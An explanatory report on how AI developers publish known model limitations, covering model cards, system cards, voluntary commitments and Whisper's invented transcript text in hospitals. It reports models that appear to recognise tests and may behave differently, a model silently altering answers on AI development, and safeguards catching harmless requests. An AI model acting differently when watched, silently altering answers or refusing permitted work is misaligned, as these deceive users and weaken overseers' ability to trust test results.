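# Publishing the known limitations of AI models, with guidance for safe use

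## What a statement of limitations is and where the practice came from

A statement of limitations is a developer's published description of what it knows its AI model does badly. Developers put these statements in technical documentation, on help pages and in the reports that accompany new models, usually with advice about what to check or which uses to avoid. The practice goes back to a 2018 proposal by researchers, most of them at Google. Companies and governments later wrote it into voluntary codes, and some legislators have since made parts of it compulsory.

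A current example is the guide that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes for programmers who send images to its models. In October 2026, the guide covered GPT-6 Astra and listed eleven caveats. In the first, OpenAI calls the model "not suitable for interpreting specialized medical images like CT scans" and tells programmers not to use it for medical advice.

Three kinds of reader might come across that sentence, and it informs a different decision for each. A software firm that builds the model into an app for clinics is a deployer, and has to decide whether the app should accept scans at all. A patient or a hurried doctor who uploads a scan is an end user, and has to decide whether to believe the answer. An outside overseer, such as a regulator, an auditor or a judge, wants to know what OpenAI knew and whom it told. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and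 Wallace (2026) discuss AI disclosure in general and ask what companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions it might inform.

OpenAI wrote the guide for deployers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT image inputs FAQ*, a help page for end users, repeats the caveat almost word for word and still calls image input a new feature. The caveat has probably been there for several generations of models, and a reader cannot tell from it whether anyone has tried the latest one on CT scans.

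### Limitations, risks, bans and disclaimers

A limitation is a known way or condition in which a model performs badly or fails, even when someone uses it in good faith. OpenAI warns in a list of limitations that its models may misinterpret rotated or upside-down text. Use guidance is what the developer tells people to do or avoid because of a limitation. In the same list, OpenAI advises programmers to enlarge small text before they send a picture.

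A risk is a possible harm, and it can come from a model that works very well. In July 2023 several AI companies agreed on a set of promises with the US government, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies promised to test for several risks, including that a model might make it easier to develop biological or chemical weapons. A model that is bad at chemistry has a limitation, but it poses less of this risk. OpenAI distinguished limitations from risks early on in a system card, the longer report that leading AI companies publish with a new model. Its *GPTV System Card*, on a version of GPT-4 that could read images, said that such models "introduce different limitations and expand the risk surface".

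A misuse ban limits what customers may do with a model. A typical one forbids using it for fraud. Such bans belong in the usage policy, which contains the developer's binding rules. A disclaimer is a general notice that output may be wrong or is no substitute for a professional. For example, OpenAI's list opens with "Vision models can make mistakes". This is true of every vision model and names no particular failure, so a reader can do little with it.

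Published lists of limitations often include policies as well. OpenAI ends its list by saying that its system blocks CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, "for safety reasons". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has likewise listed Claude's refusal to name people in photographs under the heading "Limitations". The same list includes a real limitation: Claude may hallucinate (produce fluent output that is invented or has no basis in the input) when an image is of low quality, rotated or very small. The refusal is a policy, and readers can't learn from it how well Claude could recognise a face.

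The CT-scan sentence is also a borderline case. It mentions an out-of-scope use, meaning one the developer advises against, but doesn't describe the failure. An overseer would want to know whether the model misses tumours or reports ones that aren't there, and how often. So would a deployer wondering whether a radiologist's review would be a sufficient safeguard.

### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019, gave the practice its first widely known format. The paper argued that developers released models with very little documentation, and that systematic errors came to light only after the models were in use, when the people affected reported them. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems did not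 detect her face. Her later work with colleagues showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. The paper also pointed out that machine learning had no equivalent of the datasheets that makers of electronic components supply to describe how a part performs under different test conditions.

The proposed equivalent was the model card, a document of one or two pages that covers a model's uses, test results and limitations in nine sections. The paper included a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

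| Section | What the developer should put there | In the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version and type, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind; out-of-scope uses | Cartoon smiles, finding smiling photos, describing pictures to blind people; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
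| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may change performance | Age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lighting; test results for age and gender only |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and why the developer chose them | Part of a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same detail where possible, otherwise a minimum | Another part of the same set |
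| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age and gender, with confidence intervals |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on health or safety, possible harms, precautions | Faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, missing groups, further tests, extra advice on use | No data on race or skin type; gender recorded in two classes only |

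The section on intended use was meant to show readers quickly what the model should and should not be used for. Mitchell and colleagues modelled its out-of-scope part on warning labels on food and toys. One example is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Another restricts a model to black-and-white images and refers users with colour images to a different model. Both are good examples because users can check the condition before running the model, and the second also gives them an alternative.

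The "Caveats and recommendations" section was for concerns that had not fitted elsewhere: whether the results called for more testing, whether the test data left out a relevant group, what an ideal test set would look like, and any other recommendations for use. The sample cards contain almost no recommendations for use. Every caveat about the smile detector concerns gaps in the test data, yet the tests had also shown that the model wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other groups, which a user would want to know. The paper explains this in its main text, but a reader of the card has to get it from the charts or guess it from a remark that the model is "particularly intended for younger audiences".

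The other sample card, for a model that scores online comments for toxicity, gives plainer advice. The developers did not intend the model for fully automated moderation or for judging specific individuals. The card also compared the model's first and fifth versions. The first performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already noticed, and the fifth did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a card needs updating with every release, since an old caveat can overstate or understate a new model's problems.

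*Model Cards for Model Reporting* acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and that cards were unlikely to be standardised tightly enough in the near term to prevent misleading ones, deliberate or otherwise. It recommended outside audits and feedback from users alongside the cards. It also listed seven groups of readers, including people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), a later reassessment of the format, reports a concern that such documentation suits practitioners and regulators better than those affected. The use of technical measures such as false discovery rates gives that concern some support.

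### From research proposal to public promise

OpenAI adopted the format within a year, publishing a model card with the full-size version of its language model GPT-2 in November 2019 (*GPT-2 1.5B release*). Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, still quotes the passage in which OpenAI explained that because models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction", it did not support uses that require the text to be true. The passage contains both a limitation and the out-of-scope use that follows from it. A large share of what people soon did with language models fell within that out-of-scope use.

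By 2022 several companies were selling access to such models. On 2 June that year, three of them, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, issued a *Joint recommendation for language model deployment*. They put bans on uses such as spam and fraud under the heading "Prohibit misuse", and limitations under "Mitigate unintentional harm". Because in some cases no amount of prevention removes the potential for unintended harm, they advised providers to document known weaknesses, such as bias and a tendency to write insecure code, along with safety practices specific to the model and the use.

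This last point went further than the sample model cards had. A warning about insecure code is much more useful with a procedure for reviewing the code, and a programmer needs a different procedure from someone who screens job applications. OpenAI printed statements of support from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in its *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). But these were recommendations, which the three companies that wrote them called preliminary, and nobody had promised to publish a particular report by a particular date.

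The White House commitments of July 2023 came closer to that. In the sixth of the eight commitments, the companies agreed to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Each significant new public release within scope would have a report, which should cover "significant limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use". This wording ties limitations to uses, much as the GPT-2 card did. The companies also acknowledged that users should understand the known limitations of the systems they interact with.

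The July text, though, applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could release a weaker model to millions of people without having to report on it. A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of September 2023, kept the promise but compared new models with each company's own most advanced model instead, which brought in firms behind the frontier. Neither version covered small, cheap models, although these may well have more limitations than the most advanced ones. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. They have kept the reporting commitment unevenly, and the European Union and California now require some of the disclosure by law.

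In 2023, the G7 group of large democracies adopted a nearly identical clause in its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code's third action repeats the phrase about limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use. The G7 added that developers should keep their reports up to date and make them clear enough for deployers and users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately.

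The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary, public reporting scheme for the code. Ségerie and Salter (2026) note in *Bridging frameworks* that the scheme differs from the EU's rules in both respects. It started in February 2025. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version 2.0 with smaller firms in mind, and more than 50 companies pledged to take part. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, count 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, compared with 25 published in all of 2025. The OECD will use reports received by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

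However, these reports are mostly about companies. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24 and found that 13 described company-wide practice, 10 mixed this with material on particular models, and one focused on specific models. One of the scheme's seven themes is whether an organisation publishes clear documentation of limitations for users of its systems. An overseer can learn from the answers whether a company does this, but a clinic that wants to know a model's limitations with CT scans will need another source. Bogen and colleagues also found uncertainty about whom the reports were for, which made them hard to compare and use.

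### From a known failure to a changed action

A statement of limitations protects people only if five things happen in order: the developer finds the limitation, the developer publishes it, the text reaches the person whose decision it bears on, that person understands it, and that person acts differently as a result. If each step independently had an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

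Developers won't find a limitation if nobody tests the relevant case. The companies whose systems could not detect Buolamwini's face may have had no caveat to publish for this reason. Publication also depends on the developer's candour, as Mitchell and colleagues admitted, and on which models the developer has promised to publish limitations for.

Developers have less control over whether the text reaches the right person, because a deployer often stands between them and the user. OpenAI wrote its guide for the programmers who build the clinic's app. The doctor who uses the app may never see the guide, and will learn of its warning about CT scans only if the programmers pass it on.

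Readers may not understand a statement of limitations even when it is short and honest. OpenAI writes that its model "may not perform optimally" on images with Japanese or Korean text, which could mean one wrong character per page or an unusable transcript. The phrase "specialized medical images like CT scans" is clearer, but readers may still not know whether it includes a phone photograph of a rash.

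The reader then has to act on the caveat, which is supposed to reduce overreliance, or accepting a model's output when it is wrong. A caveat can also make people reject output that is right. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones, and this requires some idea of which are which. Mitchell and colleagues left how people interpret and use the information on a card to future research. The 2022 recommendations and the 2023 commitments deal mainly with finding and publishing limitations, and the G7 code also covers understanding them. None of them calls for a developer to check whether a published limitation changed what anyone did, although the G7 code does call for monitoring incidents after release, which might reveal that it had not.

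A developer can sometimes avoid depending on readers. OpenAI's system blocks CAPTCHAs, so that item on the list takes effect even if no programmer reads it. For CT scans, the guide offers only advice, which has an effect only if readers follow it.

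## What AI developers publish about their models' limits

Publication is the easiest of the five steps to study from outside, because anyone can collect the documents and count what is in them. Some researchers have done this for the model cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face, and others have studied the leading AI companies, whose system cards can run to hundreds of pages. Both kinds of card may disappoint someone who wants to know how a particular model tends to fail, because the typical Hugging Face card is very short and the system cards are mostly about other things.

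### Model cards on Hugging Face

In 2024, Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, cite it as evidence of notable gaps in what developers wrote about limitations and evaluation. Standard model card templates have a section for bias, risks and limitations, but developers don't have to fill it in.

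The site has grown much larger since then. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models and found that 67% had a card, which leaves about 600,000 without one. The median card was about 238 words long, enough for about 26 words in each of the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. A few very long cards, the longest about 2.8 million words, raised the mean to 436 words.

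Most of these models have hardly any users, so the missing cards may matter less than the figures suggest. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started from 2.67 million models in February 2026 and removed the newest and the smallest, which left 967,002. Only 66,909 of those had at least two "likes" from users. Within that group, the most downloaded tenth had cards with a median of 451 words, compared with 230 to 240 for the unpopular models. The paper makes no causal claim. Good documentation may attract users, but well-known companies may also write longer cards and get more downloads anyway.

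A long card can omit limitations entirely. Wu and colleagues examined 18 popular cards more closely, and a keyword check found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. The test was lenient, since a card with a paragraph on intended use and nothing on limitations would pass. Six cards still had no such section, even though the 18 were unusually long, with a median of more than 1,000 words. All but one of the 18 included sample code for running the model. One of the better cards, for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, has sections on misuse, out-of-scope use, limitations and bias.

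In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) also looked at depth, grading each of eleven topics in 100 cards from the site as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its test scores and the computing power it needs. Roughly 60% covered out-of-scope use. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in detail. The cards also had little structure in common. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, and information about usage alone appeared under 97 of them, so a deployer comparing two models can't simply look up the same heading in both cards.

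Among the most-downloaded models, popularity barely predicts how often a model's card mentions safety. Chae and colleagues counted words related to safety and governance in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. All but two of the models had a card, but the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of such words. The count depended on the developer. Meta and Google used many of these words, while Alibaba used few in the cards for its Qwen models. This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that popular models have longer cards than unpopular ones. Wu and colleagues measured total length, whereas Chae and colleagues counted particular words and looked only at the most popular models.

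### The case against current cards for open models

The 500 models in that last count are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), and anyone can download, alter and repost them. The original developer usually has no practical way to monitor what happens next. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block uses it considers unsafe, but the developer of an open-weight model depends much more on documentation. Chae and colleagues argue that current cards poorly serve the people who build on these models.

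Their first complaint is that the warnings are vague. About 75% of the 500 models had some safety-specific content, but it was often just a disclaimer such as "may generate harmful content", with no description of the tests behind it, the failures observed or the conditions that make them worse. The 75% is probably too high, since much of the analysis rests on keywords. Words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers appeared in the documentation of 256 models, and words related to harmful bias in that of 183, but a single passing mention was enough to count.

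The second complaint is that model cards rarely disclose, in any standard form, which other models influenced a new model's training. Developers often train a new model partly on text that another model wrote, or on another model's judgements of which answers are better. The new model can pick up the older one's habits, including what it refuses to do. Without disclosure, a deployer who knows about a weakness in the older model has no reason to look for it in the new one.

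The third concerns rules on use. Only 106 of the 500 models came with a usage policy, and even where there is one, the licence may undercut it. More than 60% of the models had permissive open-source licences, which let people use the model for any purpose. The accepted definition of open source rules out licences that exclude particular fields of work. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, whose models made up 19% of the sample, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. These policies deal largely with misuse, but a developer who wanted to keep a model out of hospitals because it is unreliable would face the same conflict with an open-source licence.

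Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that covers a model's ancestry and its known failures under realistic conditions. They also propose a standard usage policy and a rewritten version of Apache 2.0, the most common licence in their sample. Their version replaces the copyright notice with the model card. People who redistribute Apache-licensed software already have to keep its notices, so the change would presumably require them to pass on the card too.

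One objection is that compulsory disclosures such as nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform anyone and cost a lot to produce. Chae and colleagues reply that this evidence comes from consumers, whereas the readers of model cards are developers with the skills to use them. This answers the objection for a software company choosing a model, but not for that company's customers. Enforcement is a harder problem, and Chae and colleagues concede that violations are difficult to detect when anyone can repost a model. They would rely partly on reports from other users and on platforms such as Hugging Face removing offenders.

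### Caveats in modified models

People fine-tune open models, training them further, usually on narrower data. They also quantize them, storing the weights less precisely so that the models run on cheaper hardware. Each modified version gets its own page and may get its own card. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 models over five generations back to one IBM language model, Granite 3.1. IBM's caveats would reach users of the latest generation only if several people in a row, many with no connection to IBM, had copied or linked to them.

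The evidence suggests that much gets lost. Laufer and colleagues found that cards become shorter along these family lines, and that developers increasingly fill them with template or automatically generated text. This evidence is indirect, because they measured the cards as a whole rather than the caveats in them. Licences also change from restrictive to permissive, sometimes in ways that depart from the original terms. For example, models under Meta's Llama 3 licence tend to be ancestors of models under Apache 2.0. Meta's Llama licences include a usage policy and Apache 2.0 doesn't, so the binding rules can disappear along with the advice.

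*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) is more encouraging. It reports that cards for modified models often extend the original card, and gives the example of a quantized Llama 2 chat model whose card combines original and new material. However, the sample was drawn from the 1,000 most popular models at the time and included only English cards with at least 1,000 words of description. People who write cards that long may well be more likely to copy the caveats. Both findings could be right if caveats survive in a small, well-maintained part of the site and tend to be lost elsewhere.

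Even an accurately copied caveat can be wrong, because the modification may have changed what the model does badly. Laufer and colleagues found that modified models tend to list fewer languages than their ancestors, with a strong drift towards listing only English. If the original card described good results in French, its copy could mislead users of a version fine-tuned on English text. Quantizing a model can also reduce its quality. Wu and colleagues recommend that the card for a quantized model name the original, state the method and explain what users should expect to lose.

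Automation could fill some of the gaps, but it is also weak on caveats. Toma and colleagues had a language model write cards for 48 models from their files and any associated papers, then compared them with the human-written cards. Just over half of the generated cards were entirely correct, and most of the remaining errors were minor. Unsurprisingly, they matched the human-written cards less well in sections that call for interpretation, such as "Caveats and Recommendations", since a configuration file records how large a model is but not that it fails on old photographs. The associated papers made the most difference to quality, and someone who fine-tunes a model at home is unlikely to write one.

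### System cards from the leading companies

By contrast, the leading companies publish too much. Anthropic released three system cards in 2026 for its Claude Fable models alone. The first, for Fable 5, was 319 pages long. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, a regular reader of these documents admits to skipping parts of it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and the card for Fable 5.2 came out in November. Mitchell and colleagues recommended issuing a new card with each version. Each card also covers Claude Mythos, the same underlying model with looser safeguards.

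The order of topics in the Fable 5.2 card indicates its priorities. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review, follows the card's numbering. Tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, come after a section on training. Cyberattacks are next, followed by safeguards against misuse and the model's safety when it works as an agent. Section 6 covers alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The topics closest to an ordinary user's concerns are deep inside that section: impossible tasks (6.2.2), self-serving bias (6.5.4) and honesty (6.5.5).

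Perhaps the most useful caveat for a scientist is in the section on biological threats, where Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". Anthropic had teams, some of them experts, work on two demanding research scenarios with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. Yet Anthropic also reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant, and it overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was.

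A doctoral student who asks Fable 5.2 whether an idea is original would want this warning but would have little reason to look for it under biological threats. The finding is reassuring there, because poor judgement makes the model less useful to someone designing a weapon. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes include neither a rate for these failures nor advice to check the model's citations and claims of novelty.

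Anthropic gives practical advice in a separate help page for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*. The page is arranged by what a developer might observe, which makes its guidance very convenient to use. If the model ends its turn before the work is done, a coding agent repeats existing code instead of merging it, or easy requests take too long, the developer can go straight to a section on that problem. But most of the topics are about managing the model as it works, such as approvals, progress updates and refusals, and the page doesn't cover overrated novelty.

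Mamirov and colleagues suggest that this kind of split occurs because engineers, safety teams and communications staff usually work separately, so what one group learns stays in its own documents. Under that arrangement, a safety team that discovers an everyday weakness while testing for weapons risks will report it as a result about weapons, and nobody has the job of adding it to the help page.

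Launch announcements are a third place to look. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) has headings for performance, science, safety and availability, but none for limitations. In an earlier announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had tuned the model's safeguards cautiously, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and when they were, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

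This statement is more informative than most statements of limitations because it gives both a frequency and a consequence. However, the figure counts every time the safeguards were triggered, including when they were triggered correctly, and it is an average over all kinds of work. The safeguards concern fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so a virologist is likely to face far more interruptions than a novelist.

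Fable 5 also had a limitation that users could learn about only from Anthropic's announcement, because a silently altered answer looks like any other. Anthropic announced that it would silently interfere with some answers related to building advanced AI, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" on subjects such as AI chip design. Other researchers were also angry, and Anthropic abandoned the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated two days after the launch, notes that an earlier version of the card described the initial form of its safeguards on AI development. Publication led to a change in this case because the people affected read about the policy within days and objected.

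System cards cover some everyday failures directly, but often in relative terms. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model that it has since replaced, Anthropic summarised hallucination as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Readers who don't know how often Sonnet 4.6 hallucinated can't tell from that summary how often Sonnet 5 does.

OpenAI's and Google's cards had similar priorities in 2025, when Mamirov and colleagues compared those for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both since superseded. OpenAI had the most extensive safety evaluations of the five companies they reviewed, covering biological risks, cybersecurity, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Google gave detailed information on training data, architecture, sustainability and severe risks. OpenAI, like Anthropic, also describes everyday limitations on separate pages, such as its guide to image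 input, which gives no error rate for CT scans.

### How well companies kept the reporting promise

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies that signed the commitments were keeping them. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

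The sixth commitment, on public reporting, was one of the better kept, with an average of 64%. Wang and colleagues split it into seven indicators. The table gives their results for five of the companies, including Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Stability AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
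| Limitations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appropriate uses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inappropriate uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Societal risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Adversarial testing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Score for public reporting** | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 57% |
| **Score for all eight commitments** | 83.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 36.7% |

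The company with the best overall score failed on both limitations and appropriate uses. Stability AI passed on both, with less than half of OpenAI's overall score. A company can therefore score high on transparency and still give ordinary users poor information. All 16 companies reported capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know what their models can do. At least 11 reported limitations.

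OpenAI scored zero even though it had already discussed limitations in documents such as the card for the image-reading version of GPT-4. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, accepted only limitations specific to that model rather than to AI in general, and gave a zero whenever their search turned up too little. The two people who did the scoring initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. Wang and colleagues also complain that companies bury important documents several layers deep. But if researchers who reviewed hundreds of documents could not find an adequate statement of limitations for OpenAI's main product, few customers would have found one.

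The companies had also promised to support efforts to help citizens understand what AI can and can't do. Wang and colleagues found that no company had met that indicator, although passing the one on limitations was fairly common. A company could pass the limitations indicator by publishing a technical document that almost no members of the public would read.

The scores are almost two years out of date, and they record whether a company reported something rather than how well. Mamirov and colleagues tried to measure completeness for 50 models. They had three language models judge what a web search found on each topic and took the majority judgment. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Hallucination was one of the weakest topics, with the 50 models together losing 124 of the 200 available points.

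That scorecard allots 4 points out of 100 to hallucination, 3 to out-of-scope use, and 20 to a section on critical risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. It has no separate entry for limitations. A developer who wrote documentation to score well would have little reason to tell users about rotated images or unfinished tasks.

The best-known ranking of AI developers' transparency, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, assesses companies every year on 100 indicators, covering how they build their models, the models' capabilities and risks, and how people use them. Mamirov and colleagues point out that the index relies on data from the developers themselves, and in their own work counted only what outsiders can find online, which is closer to what a customer can see.

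### Why severe risks come first

There are good reasons for a system card to focus on severe risks. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model, so a caveat would not have helped them protect themselves. Their safety depends on whether the company releases the model and with what safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that without safeguards the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". The test results in a system card let outsiders check the company's decision. Users can also discover many everyday failures for themselves, such as a half-finished task, but almost none of them could test whether a model helps with a bioweapon. And a general-purpose model has too many uses for any list of its everyday limitations to be complete.

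Critics have found the cards inadequate even as evidence about severe risks. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Fable 5.2 had not crossed the next threshold for biological danger, but wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing it. Without knowing this, an overseer can see that a score has risen but can't tell how close it is to the threshold. Mowshowitz disagreed outright with Anthropic's decision on one of its autonomy thresholds.

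Another criticism is that test results may not carry over to real use, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic reported how often this seemed to happen. In 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This matters to ordinary users because a model that is more careful in tests than in real use would have more limitations than its card suggests.

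The argument about priorities is also weaker than it looks, because developers can describe everyday limitations without giving severe risks less space. They will never list every failure, but they can tell users about the ones they have already found. Anthropic's testers had done the harder work when they established that Fable 5.2 misjudges novelty. Adding the finding to the prompting guide, with a suggestion to have a specialist check any claim that an idea is new, would take a paragraph.

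## OpenAI's Whisper in hospitals

Whisper is a speech transcription model that OpenAI released with open weights in September 2022 and later also sold access to on its own servers. Its model card covers everyday failures better than most. In it, OpenAI disclosed that the model sometimes writes sentences nobody spoke, and advised against high-risk uses. Two years later, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation, reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool based on Whisper to write up medical visits.

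### Why Whisper invents text

Whisper processes audio in stretches of up to 30 seconds. It writes the transcript a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from both the sound and the text so far. The earlier words help it pick the right one when a speaker mumbles. But it can still produce a plausible next sentence when nobody is speaking, even though the audio then provides very little information. OpenAI similarly hypothesizes in the card that the model combines transcribing the audio with predicting the next word from its general knowledge of language.

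The training data probably makes this worse. OpenAI trained the first version on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, and many of those transcripts were unreliable. The text Whisper makes up often resembles the closing words of an online video, such as "Thank you for watching!"

Whisper also estimates whether a stretch of audio contains speech, so that software can skip the silent parts, but the estimate is often wrong. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Barański and colleagues found the large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, by Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), reports 86.88% for the same version on a different set of sounds, so the rate evidently depends a lot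 on the sounds. Neither figure applies to a medical consultation, which is mostly speech, but consultations have gaps while a doctor examines the patient or types.

### The wording of the card

In the model card for *whisper-large-v3-turbo*, a recent version, OpenAI warns that output "may include texts that are not actually spoken in the audio input", which it calls hallucination. In a different section, it recommends "against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", because transcription errors there could make the results much worse. It also strongly recommends that users test the models thoroughly in their own setting before deploying them.

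OpenAI's *Whisper*, the model card for large-v3, contained these sentences in July 2024, three months before the Associated Press story. They were unchanged in August 2026.

Press accounts make the advice sound firmer and broader than it is. Burke and Schellmann wrote that OpenAI had warned against using the tool in "high-risk domains", and later quoted the phrase about decision-making contexts as though it were a separate recommendation. In the card, both phrases are in a single recommendation, which gives decision-making as its only example of high risk. OpenAI doesn't mention medicine or hospitals. The more natural reading is that the advice still covers a doctor's notes, because other doctors will prescribe drugs based on them, although a company could argue that the notes are a record and that the doctor makes the decisions.

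The card also omits much that a deployer would need, including a rate for invented text and any mention of silence. Its one practical remedy, a pair of technical settings, is for repeated text. Just before the warning about hallucination, OpenAI praises the model's robustness to background noise and technical language, which a company making medical software would look for.

Hugging Face's card for an earlier version of Whisper used to give an example of a common hallucination, the closing words of a YouTube video: "Thank you for listening. Please subscribe to the channel". In an undated edit titled *Update README.md*, Hugging Face employee ArthurZ added the advice against high-risk uses and replaced the example, the only one readers had of this failure, with OpenAI's general wording.

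### How often Whisper invented text

The main evidence on ordinary speech comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed study that used 13,140 clips averaging about ten seconds, taken from interviews with 437 people. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The interviewees talked about their lives, described pictures or retold stories such as Cinderella.

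Koenecke and colleagues ran each clip through OpenAI's paid service twice, in April and May 2023. Whisper's invented text usually changed between runs, so they flagged clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. They then checked the flagged clips by hand. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl in April, and one about dipping sticks in egg wash in May.

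Whisper invented text in at least 187 clips, or 1.4%. The true number is probably higher, because the method would miss a sentence that Whisper invented identically both times it transcribed the clip.

The 187 clips produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these harmful. About 19% of the 312 contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% "false authority", such as web links or thanks to viewers. The last group would do little damage in a medical record, since any doctor would notice that the text was out of place. An invented health condition is much more dangerous because it looks plausible. Burke and Schellmann report another example from the study's recordings, a non-existent drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

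Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia, compared with 1.2% of clips from other speakers. The gap remained when the researchers matched the groups on age, sex, education and other characteristics. Pauses seem to explain much of it. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the others. In a statistical model that included pauses and the number of words, pauses predicted invented text, while aphasia was no longer a clear predictor. Hospitals also treat many very old people and people speaking a second language, and Koenecke and colleagues suggest that these groups may face the same problem.

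The rate of about 1% applies to ten-second clips, and a fifteen-minute consultation contains 90 of them. If each clip independently had a 1% chance of containing invented text, about 60% of consultations would contain some. This is only a rough illustration, since consultations differ from interviews and software usually processes a long recording in longer stretches.

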